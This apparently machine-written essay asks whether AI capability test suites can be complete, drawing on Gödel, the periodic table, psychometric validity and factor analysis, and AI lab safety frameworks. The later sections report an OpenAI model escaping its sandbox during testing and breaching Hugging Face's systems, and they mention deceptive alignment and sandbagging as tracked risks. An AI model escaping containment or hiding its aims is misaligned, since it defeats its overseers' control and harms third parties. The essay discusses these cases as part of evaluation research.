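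To prove the theorem, Gödel gave each formula and proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then build, for a system F, a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F did contain a proof of G, the existence of that proof would be a fact about numbers that is provable in F. F would then also contain a proof that G is false, so it would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore contains no proof of G, and G is true. Ruling out a proof of G's negation takes slightly more than consistency, but Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, credits J. B. Rosser with an improved version of the theorem in 1936 that needs only consistency.

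Adding G as an axiom gives a larger system, F′, in which G has a one-line proof, but F′ is still incomplete. Proofs in F′ can use the new axiom, so having a proof in F′ is a different property from having a proof in F. Gödel's construction applied to F′ produces a new sentence, G′, which is true exactly when F′ contains no proof of G′. Adding G′ leads to a third such sentence, and so on. Adding infinitely many axioms by some rule doesn't help either, as long as there is still a mechanical way to recognise them. Gödel's second theorem says that such a system can't prove its own consistency. If that consistency is added as an axiom, the enlarged system still can't prove its own consistency, as *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* on Encyclopedia.com explains.

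An evaluation suite that is complete in March and has a gap by June resembles Gödel's incomplete systems, but only by analogy. A suite has no axioms or proofs, and its results are observations of a machine. Gödel also gave a method for constructing, for any suitable system, a true sentence it cannot prove, which guarantees that there will always be another gap. Nobody has a comparable method for finding the capabilities a suite misses. Requirement lists grow for different reasons, such as new tools and new uses, and Gödel's theorem doesn't settle whether they must keep growing. If only finitely many capabilities matter, the theorem doesn't rule out a suite that tests them all.

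Gödel needed an exact definition of everything to be covered before he could prove that first-order logic is complete and that arithmetic is not. "Capabilities that matter" has no such definition, so at present nobody could prove that a test suite is complete or that it is incomplete.

### Missing elements and a missing column

The case closest to a coverage table comes from chemistry. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals, which put related elements in the same group. He took the empty places in his table to be undiscovered elements, and in 1871 he predicted the properties of three of them in detail from those of their neighbours. Chemists found gallium in 1875, with an atomic weight of 70 where he had predicted 68. Scandium followed in 1879 (predicted 44, found 45) and germanium in 1886 (predicted 72,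 found 73).

In his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev also reported that the table had corrected measurements of atomic weight. Some chemists had put beryllium's at 13.5, which did not fit the table, and later work supported 9. Tellurium's place in the table seemed to require it to be lighter than iodine, and he reported a new measurement of about 125 as confirmation. But by 1897 all the recent measurements gave 127.7, slightly more than iodine's 127.

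In the same lecture, Mendeleev called helium an "imaginary substance". Astronomers knew it only from a line in the Sun's light, and he thought the line probably came from a known element under unusual conditions. But he added that his law needed further improvement before chemists could rely on it for discoveries, and the next discovery showed that the law did need improvement.

In January 1895 Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced argon, a gas from ordinary air that formed no compounds. Every group in the periodic table consisted of elements that react, so argon fit none of them. Its atomic weight of about 40 put it between potassium and calcium, two very reactive metals with no gap between them in the table. Many chemists, including Mendeleev, at first doubted that it was an element. According to the Linda Hall Library, they suggested it might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms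 per molecule.

Within months Ramsay had obtained helium from a uranium mineral. It was just as unreactive, with an atomic weight of 4, so the two gases could belong to one family. *An Undiscovered Gas* (1897) noted that in several neighbouring groups the atomic weight rose by about 16 from the first member to the second, and by about 20 from the second to the third. The same steps from helium to argon pointed to an unknown gas with a weight of 20. Ramsay and his assistant Morris Travers heated almost every mineral they could get and collected gas from springs in the Pyrenees, without success. They found the gas, neon, in 1898, once they could separate air by liquefying it. They found krypton and xenon the same way, and the periodic table gained a new column.

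A gap in the periodic table is visible when the elements around it are known. A missing column leaves no gap, and nobody publicly predicted a family of unreactive gases while argon was the only one known. Coverage tables for AI benchmarks have the same weakness, because they can't show a category of capability that nobody has listed.

### Moseley's whole numbers

Chemists went on finding elements after argon, and each discovery filled a place without telling them how many places there were. Henry Moseley, a young physicist in Manchester, found a way to count them. In the experiments that Moseley (1913), in *The High-Frequency Spectra of the Elements*, describes, he fired electrons at samples of different elements and used a crystal to measure the frequency of the X-rays that came off. For the strongest X-ray line of each element, with frequency ν, he calculated

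Q = √(ν / ¾ν₀),

where ν₀ is a constant from the study of ordinary light spectra. The values rose in almost perfectly equal steps: 22.98 for chromium, 23.99 for manganese, 24.99 for iron, 26.00 for cobalt, 27.04 for nickel. Between calcium (19.00) and titanium (20.99) the step was twice as long, because he had no sample of scandium, the element between them. Cobalt came before nickel, as its chemistry required, although it is heavier.

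Moseley concluded that something fundamental in the atom increases by one unit from each element to the next, and that it could only be the electric charge on the nucleus. This is the atomic number, which is one more than Q for these elements. It explained why atomic weight had been an imperfect guide to the order of the elements. Argon is number 18 and potassium 19, and tellurium is 52 and iodine 53, although the first element in each pair is heavier. Since the atomic number is always whole, there can be no undiscovered element between 18 and 19.

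In a second paper, in 1914, Moseley extended the series from aluminium (13) to gold (79) and found no known element for the numbers 43, 61 and 75. He wrote that "three, and only three, more elements are likely to exist" in that range. He could check this claim because the measurements would not have fallen on a smooth line if he had left too many or too few places for unknown elements.

Four elements were in fact missing. Moseley had measured nothing between erbium (68) and tantalum (73), and he had accepted a chemist's report that thulium was really two elements. This moved ytterbium and lutetium up one place each, so lutetium, which belongs at 71, filled number 72. The X-ray law had given him the right number of places, but he had matched them to a faulty list of known elements. He noticed the mistake soon afterwards. In June 1914 he X-rayed a sample of "celtium", which the French chemist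 Georges Urbain believed was a new element, and saw none of the lines that number 72 should produce. Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy found element 72, hafnium, in 1922. Moseley had expected the missing elements to be easy to find, but chemists didn't identify the last of them, number 61, until 1945.

Moseley acknowledged that his count also had limits. It applied between aluminium and gold, and it couldn't show how far the series continues beyond the heaviest known element. Physicists have since made elements up to number 118. Within his range, though, he could say how many elements were missing and what X-rays each would give off, which he couldn't have learned from any number of new discoveries.

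AI evaluators have no comparable measurement for capabilities. Neither do psychologists, who have argued for decades about how well a test can represent an ability. If a list of capabilities includes finding flaws in source code and tricking an employee into giving up a password, no measurement can show a regulator how many other capabilities belong between them.

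## Whether a test can represent a whole domain of ability

Psychologists face a simpler form of the evaluator's problem. A vocabulary test might use 40 words to estimate how many of the tens of thousands of words in a language someone knows. The usual defence is that the 40 words are a fair sample of the rest. A test whose questions fairly represent its subject has content validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) write in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that test-makers ordinarily establish it by defining a universe of possible questions and sampling systematically from it.

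### Questions as a sample

A small test can represent a very large domain if its items are drawn at random from that domain. If someone draws 40 words at random from a dictionary and a student knows 30 of them, the student probably knows between 62% and 88% of the dictionary. With 400 words and 300 correct answers, the range narrows to between 71% and 79%. An evaluation suite built this way wouldn't need to include every task in a domain, and testers could calculate how far its score is likely to be from the system's score on the whole domain.

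The psychologist Robert Tryon based an account of test reliability on this idea in 1957. For him, a test is reliable to the extent that people's scores on it agree with the scores they would get on the whole domain. If a test has k questions and the average correlation between two of them is r, the squared correlation between the test score and the domain score is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

provided that the unwritten questions behave like the written ones. When r is 0.2, ten questions give 0.71 and 40 give 0.91, so questions that are only loosely related can add up to a good measure.

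Cronbach and colleagues (1972) developed generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. The theory extends the idea beyond questions to other things that vary, such as who marks the answers and on which day. Researchers estimate how much scores change with each of these, and use this to estimate how far a result would carry over to other questions, markers and days. AI evaluators could do the same for the tasks, harness and grader in an agent test.

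Treating a test as a sample of a domain requires a population to sample from. Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that psychological tests have no such population. A population can be infinite, but there must in principle be a way to list its members, and nobody has a rule that generates every possible test. Test writers make up questions that seem suitable instead of sampling them from a list.

Her objection is stronger in some domains than in others. There are exactly 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and a computer can pick from them at random, but no rule generates every way to trick an employee into giving up a password.

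McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, concedes much of this but defends the infinite domain. He reasons that anyone who reports an ability with a margin of error must be estimating something, and that the best candidate is the score on an unlimited set of questions of the same kind. Otherwise, adding or removing one question would change what the test measures. The domain must be defined clearly enough for a test writer to know whether a new question belongs, and it must contain enough such questions. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies runs out of questions after nine, but McDonald suggests that Haydn's 104 may provide "a virtual infinity".

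McDonald accepts that writing questions isn't random sampling. Test-makers probably write their best questions first, and later ones fit the definition less well or start to fall into separate groups. His statistical method doesn't need a representative sample, but it requires all the questions to measure the same ability, and test-makers can check that only for questions that already exist.

Anthropic's benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities has the problem Loevinger described. The domain that matters is all the flaws a model could find. The benchmark contains only flaws that people found and published, so it probably over-represents the kinds people are good at finding. Mythos 5.2's score of 89.6% is weak evidence of how it would do on the kinds people miss, and adding more published flaws wouldn't strengthen that evidence.

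### What a score means

An employer can check a test of sales aptitude against later sales, but nobody has an independent measure of reasoning to check a reasoning test against. Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper for cases like the reasoning test. They used "construct" for the ability or trait a test is meant to measure, and "construct validity" for the evidence that the test measures it.

That evidence comes from a network of predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, people should score higher before surgery and lower after taking a tranquilliser, and their scores should agree with other signs of anxiety. When a prediction fails, the questionnaire, the theory of anxiety or the experiment may be wrong. The two prompt-injection benchmarks fail this sort of check because they gave opposite results for the same three models, so at least one of them measures something narrower than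 its label suggests.

Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to dividing validity into separate types such as content and construct, partly because the division left out the consequences of acting on scores. He treated all the evidence as bearing on what a score means. He also named the fault of leaving out part of the ability "construct underrepresentation" and distinguished it from letting scores depend on something irrelevant.

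A multiple-choice exam on hacking leaves out part of the ability, because it never requires a model to keep an attack going over many steps. It also rewards an unrelated skill, because a model can gain marks by spotting implausible options. When a test is meant to rule out an ability, the omission is the worse fault, because a model may be weak at the part tested and strong at the rest.

The textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* points out that validity is a matter of degree. But a certificate's measurement condition is either met or not, so someone has to decide how much validity is enough.

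### Why the list of abilities depends on the tests

Testers could guard against leaving something out if they had a list of an ability's parts. Psychologists have tried to get such lists by factor analysis. They give many tests to many people. When people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, the psychologists attribute the correlation to a shared ability, called a factor. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor accounts for the whole correlation between two tests, that correlation is the product of their loadings.

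An example adapted from one by Godfrey Thomson, which McDonald reports, shows how much depends on the choice of tests. If four tests, on vocabulary, arithmetic, analogies and general knowledge, each load 0.5 on a single factor, then every pair correlates at 0.25.

- Add a paper-folding test that correlates at 0.4 with each of the four. One factor still fits, and paper folding has a loading of 0.8.
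- Replace it with a map-reading test that correlates at 0.2 with each of the four. One factor fits again, and map reading has a loading of 0.4.
- Now include both. One factor predicts that they correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the real figure is 0.70, they share something that the other four tests lack, and the analyst has to add a second factor, perhaps spatial ability.

The people who took the tests had spatial ability, but neither set of five tests could reveal it. Similarly, argon looked like an oddity to chemists until they found helium, which belongs to the same group.

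Psychologists' lists of abilities differ partly for this reason. Charles Spearman, who introduced the method in 1904, found one general factor and a further ability specific to each test. In 1938 Louis Thurstone analysed more than 50 tests taken by university students and found seven abilities, including verbal comprehension, number and memory. Students vary less in general ability than the general public, which made a general factor harder to see.

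J. P. Guilford first drew up a grid of five mental operations, four kinds of content and six kinds of product, then set out to build tests for each of its 120 cells. He later enlarged the grid to 150 cells and then 180. In 1973 John Horn and John Knapp showed that his method of fitting the data supported randomly generated theories about as well as it supported his own.

In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and identified one general factor, eight broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones. Psychologists have since merged his scheme with Cattell and Horn's into Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls the theory dynamic and notes that researchers keep reorganising it. The list of abilities has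 kept changing for over a century, although the human mind has presumably hardly changed in that time.

Language models change, and their factors are even less settled. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who build ability scales for AI, compare three analyses from 2023 to 2025, which found three, one and two factors. They attribute the disagreement partly to the narrow choice of benchmarks and partly to the changing set of models. Factor analysis detects only differences between models, so no factor appears for an ability that every model in a generation has, or that none has. The method would therefore miss a dangerous ability that no current model has until some models acquired it.

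### The argument from few abilities

All but Guilford's list are very short compared with the number of things people can do. That is the basis for the strongest argument that a finite suite could be complete:

1. Every mental task, including those that nobody has thought of yet, draws on abilities from one short list.
2. Testers can measure how much of each ability a system has and how much of each a task demands.
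3. A system succeeds when its abilities meet the task's demands.
4. A finite suite that measures the abilities therefore shows which tasks the system can do, whether or not anyone has listed them.

If this is right, a requirement list can grow without making the suite incomplete. When the regulator in the earlier example adds spreading across a network to its list in June, the suite has already measured the planning and technical knowledge this requires. The ADeLe Team accept the first step as a working assumption. They expect that tasks, however many there are, may reduce to a moderate set of basic capabilities found to different degrees in humans, animals and machines.

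The argument also has a practical advantage over a coverage table because it yields predictions. If the list lacks an important ability, forecasts of how a system will perform on new tasks should be inaccurate.

Step 3 is also a substantial assumption. Knowing the elements in a compound doesn't tell a chemist whether it is poisonous. Similarly, a system might have each ability a task needs without being able to use them together.

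### Ten domains borrowed from people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply a list of human abilities to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, and gives each of the ten remaining domains 10% of the total score.

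| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

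Hendrycks and colleagues fix the abilities but not the tests. They describe the tasks, and anyone can assess a model on them by hand with the best evaluations available at the time. This is a sensible defence against saturation, because assessors can replace a test that has become too easy, but two assessors may give the same model different scores.

A score of 100% is supposed to mean that no ability is missing, so the list of domains has to be right. The theory of human abilities doesn't determine that list for machines, and researchers who start from it arrive at different lists. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* keeps five domains and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. A model without a body could therefore score 100% on the Hendrycks scale but no more than 50% on the LAPITHS scale. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive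 coevolution* reduces the ten domains to two dimensions and leaves vision and hearing out of both.

An audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed for other purposes, from later choices, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and calls for disclosure of those choices. It also notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether a model's performance when prompted is enough. The exclusion matters for safety because a regulator could not tell from a model's AGI score whether it can act on its own for a week.

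Human abilities also tend to go together. People with large vocabularies usually do better than average on tests of reasoning too, so a short test is a fair guide to abilities it leaves out. A language model, however, has a large vocabulary because its developers trained it on enormous amounts of text. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. Testers can't infer one ability from another in such uneven systems.

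A list of human abilities may also be incomplete for machines for another reason. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of how people differ doesn't apply to the individual. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is largely a model of such differences, so an ability that everyone shared equally would not appear in it, however necessary that ability was.

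The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* may describe an ability that tests have missed. The blogger asked a model to make a change, then asked whether the change was a good idea, and the model said it wasn't. The blogger compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they ask for and then tells them it looks awful. People expect any competent adult to raise such concerns beforehand, so test-makers had little reason to test for it. The blogger admits they can't name what is missing, which makes the complaint hard to test, and the problem may have more to do with what models tend to do than with what they can do. But a missing ability would probably first show up as a series of odd failures that nobody has a name for.

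### Predicting results on unseen tasks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested the argument from few abilities much more stringently. They defined 18 dimensions in advance, drawing on research into humans, animals and AI, rather than extracting abilities from scores by factor analysis. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI, although each accounts for a tenth of the AGI score.

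Each dimension has a written scale from 0 (the question makes no such demand) to 5 and above, with example questions for every level. The team collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o rated every question on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (correlations of 0.75 to 0.94).

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the questions behind that estimate correctly. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which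 other models the researchers tested, whereas in factor analysis it would.

The team trained a simple program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether that model would answer correctly. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher likelihood of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. One comparison program used a numerical summary of the question's words, and another was a language model trained to read the question itself.

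| Questions to forecast | 18 scales and guessability | Word summary | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks held back from training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks held back | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

These averages give more weight to the stronger models. The first column includes one more rating, for how hard it is to guess the answer. On familiar tasks, the scales predict no better than a language model that reads the question. They predict better on unfamiliar material, as the argument from few abilities implies. The result is good evidence that a modest list of abilities accounts for a lot of what language models can and can't do. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that the program puts one pair in four in the wrong order, and a regulator deciding whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing would need much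 more accurate predictions.

The scales can also be used to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou and colleagues, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the abilities their questions were found to measure. The highest match was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems, and nine of the 14 scored zero. A civil service exam that claims to test logical reasoning also relies heavily on several other abilities, so a model could do badly on it because it lacks knowledge. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time have too narrow a range of difficulty to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

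The team judges other people's benchmarks by its own scales, and a different rule for what counts as measuring an ability would give different percentages. Still, it is hard to attribute nine zeros out of 14 to the choice of rule. Developers who listed these benchmarks in a coverage table under their original names would fill many cells with the wrong tests.

### Whether the list survives the next generation

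Zhou and colleagues held back tasks and benchmarks from training, but they did not use results from an old generation of models to forecast those of a new one. In the main experiments, they trained a separate program on each model's own answers, so a new model has to take the tests itself. That is reasonable, but it means the study supports predictions about new tasks more than predictions about new systems.

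The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly. The researchers warn that they had very few questions at level 5 or above, and that the best models still often succeeded at that level. Although the scales have no upper limit, the difficulty of the questions does, and most of them would be too easy for the models of 2026. The researchers propose a second set of scales for the hardest questions, which would keep old and new results comparable.

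Forecasts were worse for o1, a newer kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering, than for GPT-4o. When the team held back whole benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. They attribute most of the decline to gaps in the questions, especially the shortage of hard ones. That is plausible, but the same decline would appear if reasoning models relied on abilities that the 18 scales don't capture, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

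Good forecasts also support the list of abilities less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the dimensions predict almost as well as the full set. Leaving an ability off the list may therefore barely reduce the forecasts' accuracy, as long as the benchmarks seldom require it. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions were usable for measuring how well a system models other minds, which it would need to do to deceive someone. A list can produce good forecasts while lacking an ability that matters only in tasks the benchmarks leave out, and the most dangerous tasks are among the most likely to be left out.

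The study used only text questions and did not test agents that act through tools. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and have asked other researchers to help extend the scales. The argument from few abilities remains untested for the capabilities that worry regulators most until someone rates tasks such as escaping from a sandbox on scales like these, and then forecasts which models will complete them.

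## Why required capabilities change and whether a final list could exist

Several AI developers publish a list of the dangerous capabilities they test for, usually in a document called a safety framework. For each capability, they set the levels at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of these frameworks include a procedure for updates, so the companies don't expect their lists to be final. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised theirs more than once, and have made opposite decisions about whether to test how well a model can manipulate people.

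### How two companies' lists have changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for categories nobody had thought of. A model would reach "Critical", the highest level, for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

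In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its system for evaluating AI risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories in the new version as a whole, while others had concerns about it.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The third added "harmful manipulation", which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes as misusing a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour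 in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants.

| Date | Company | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Starts with cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Starts with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its aims differ from its developers' |
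| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion, makes AI self-improvement a category, and moves nuclear weapons and self-replication to a research list |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Merges misalignment with machine learning research and adds lower warning levels |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a second list, for regulators, that includes harmful manipulation |

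OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a capability. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe, not possible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems it raises need solutions across society.

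The speed of the harm may explain the difference between the companies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also notes that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society has defences against it. Google DeepMind treats this as a reason for less costly security, while OpenAI's criteria could exclude a slow, reversible harm. The companies may therefore agree about what models can do and still have different lists.

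If OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure, it can much more easily have a test for every item on its list. It puts the capabilities that are hardest to measure, such as sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards, on a separate research list. Its coverage of the tracked list can look complete because the difficult items are on the other list.

OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, lists cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower bar than in the 2025 framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI calls its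 approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Both lists remain in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A test suite could cover that whole list but not all of the one OpenAI wrote for regulators.

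An item can also change while its name stays the same. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit serious unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Under that wording, a model that failed on even one project would not have met this criterion. The 2025 wording requires success only on many well-protected critical systems.

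### When models outgrow the tests

A list can also stay the same while its tests become useless. For example, François Chollet, a software engineer, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, and two harder versions have followed. All three have the same aim, which is to find puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI systems can't. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

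| Test | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (preview of OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness, November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% (best model in the original paper) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, November 2026) |

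ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, compared with 70.3% in the standard harness. Models took about five years to do well on the first ARC-AGI test and about eight months to do well on the third.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues meant it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but thought models might pass 50% by the end of that year. Its makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026. The 2025 models had no tools, so some of the rise on the original exam may come from tools such as web search.

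When evaluators replace a saturated test with a harder one, the new test may also measure different abilities. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, require a model to explore and plan as well as spot patterns.

### Cryptography and the lists

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the attack. On 3 December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described statements from US agencies and from eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had also found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

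Some published suites had tested cryptography before then, including Cybench, a 2024 benchmark built from hacking competitions. But the organisers of such competitions plant the weakness and know the answer. Success on these puzzles, like a high score on published software vulnerabilities, is weak evidence that a model can find a new flaw in an algorithm that experts have studied for years.

Neither version of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds mentions breaking cryptographic algorithms, and Google DeepMind's thresholds don't either. The GPT-6.2 system card has no separate heading for it among the capabilities assessed, though companies may have tested for it privately or under a broader heading. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes devising "novel strategies for cyberattacks", which could cover breaking an algorithm mathematically. If it does, the capability was listed but lacked an adequate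 public test; otherwise, nobody had listed it.

Mowshowitz thinks anyone who claims AI will only do a given list of things is reasoning from a bad premise. The cryptography findings are good evidence that current lists leave things out or describe them too loosely to guide testing, but they don't establish that every future list will.

### Four causes of change

Requirement lists and suites change for four reasons, and each has a different effect on a certificate.

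**Models gain abilities.** In August 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that it did, making Astra the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold. The capability had been on the list since 2023, so the list didn't need a new entry. A certificate that older models lacked this capability could still be true, but it wouldn't apply to Astra.

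That summer, another OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the company's chief scientist in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise its framework and said it needed an approach that goes beyond the current one.

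**Tests stop discriminating.** Saturation leaves old certificates unaffected, but the suite can't support new ones until someone replaces the test.

**Tools and uses change.** *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as adding to the resources a person already has, so how much more they need before a harm becomes feasible depends on the person. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial of 153 people, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. If laboratory services became easier to obtain, the ability to write protocols could become more dangerous without any change in the model. OpenAI reassesses a model after a major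 change in how people can use it, such as a release of its weights.

Institutions can change which capabilities they require. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list after adopting new criteria for what belongs there, although its models hadn't become less persuasive. Manipulation returned when OpenAI wrote a list to satisfy regulators. A test suite can therefore lose or regain relative completeness because of an institution's decision.

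In the earlier example, a regulator adds an item in June. Comparing the March and June lists wouldn't show whether the March certificate had been false, but a dated reason for each change often would. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a change log that gives a reason for dropping persuasion, though Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log is incomplete.

### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

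Evaluators can anticipate abilities that develop gradually and add tests in time, but Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that many abilities don't develop this way. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's arithmetic scores, for instance, stayed near zero as the model grew, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

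In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long, the model gets each symbol right independently with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99, this chance rises from 3% to 35% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers by how close they were to correct, the improvement looked smooth.

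The reply explains many of the sudden jumps, but it should reassure a regulator less than it might seem to. An exploit with one wrong step usually doesn't work, so p¹⁰ is closer to what matters than p. The smooth measure gives useful warning only if testers chose it beforehand, which they can't do for an ability they haven't thought of.

Some recent work looks beyond the shape of these curves. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a jump in a score isn't enough to show emergence, and that there should also be evidence that the model has reorganised internally, for example by replacing many special cases with a simpler general description. A test that records only whether answers are right can't provide that evidence.

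Other researchers have found a smooth overall trend. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. CSIS cites a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If that length doubles every four months, models will be able to complete hacking tasks eight times as long after a year.

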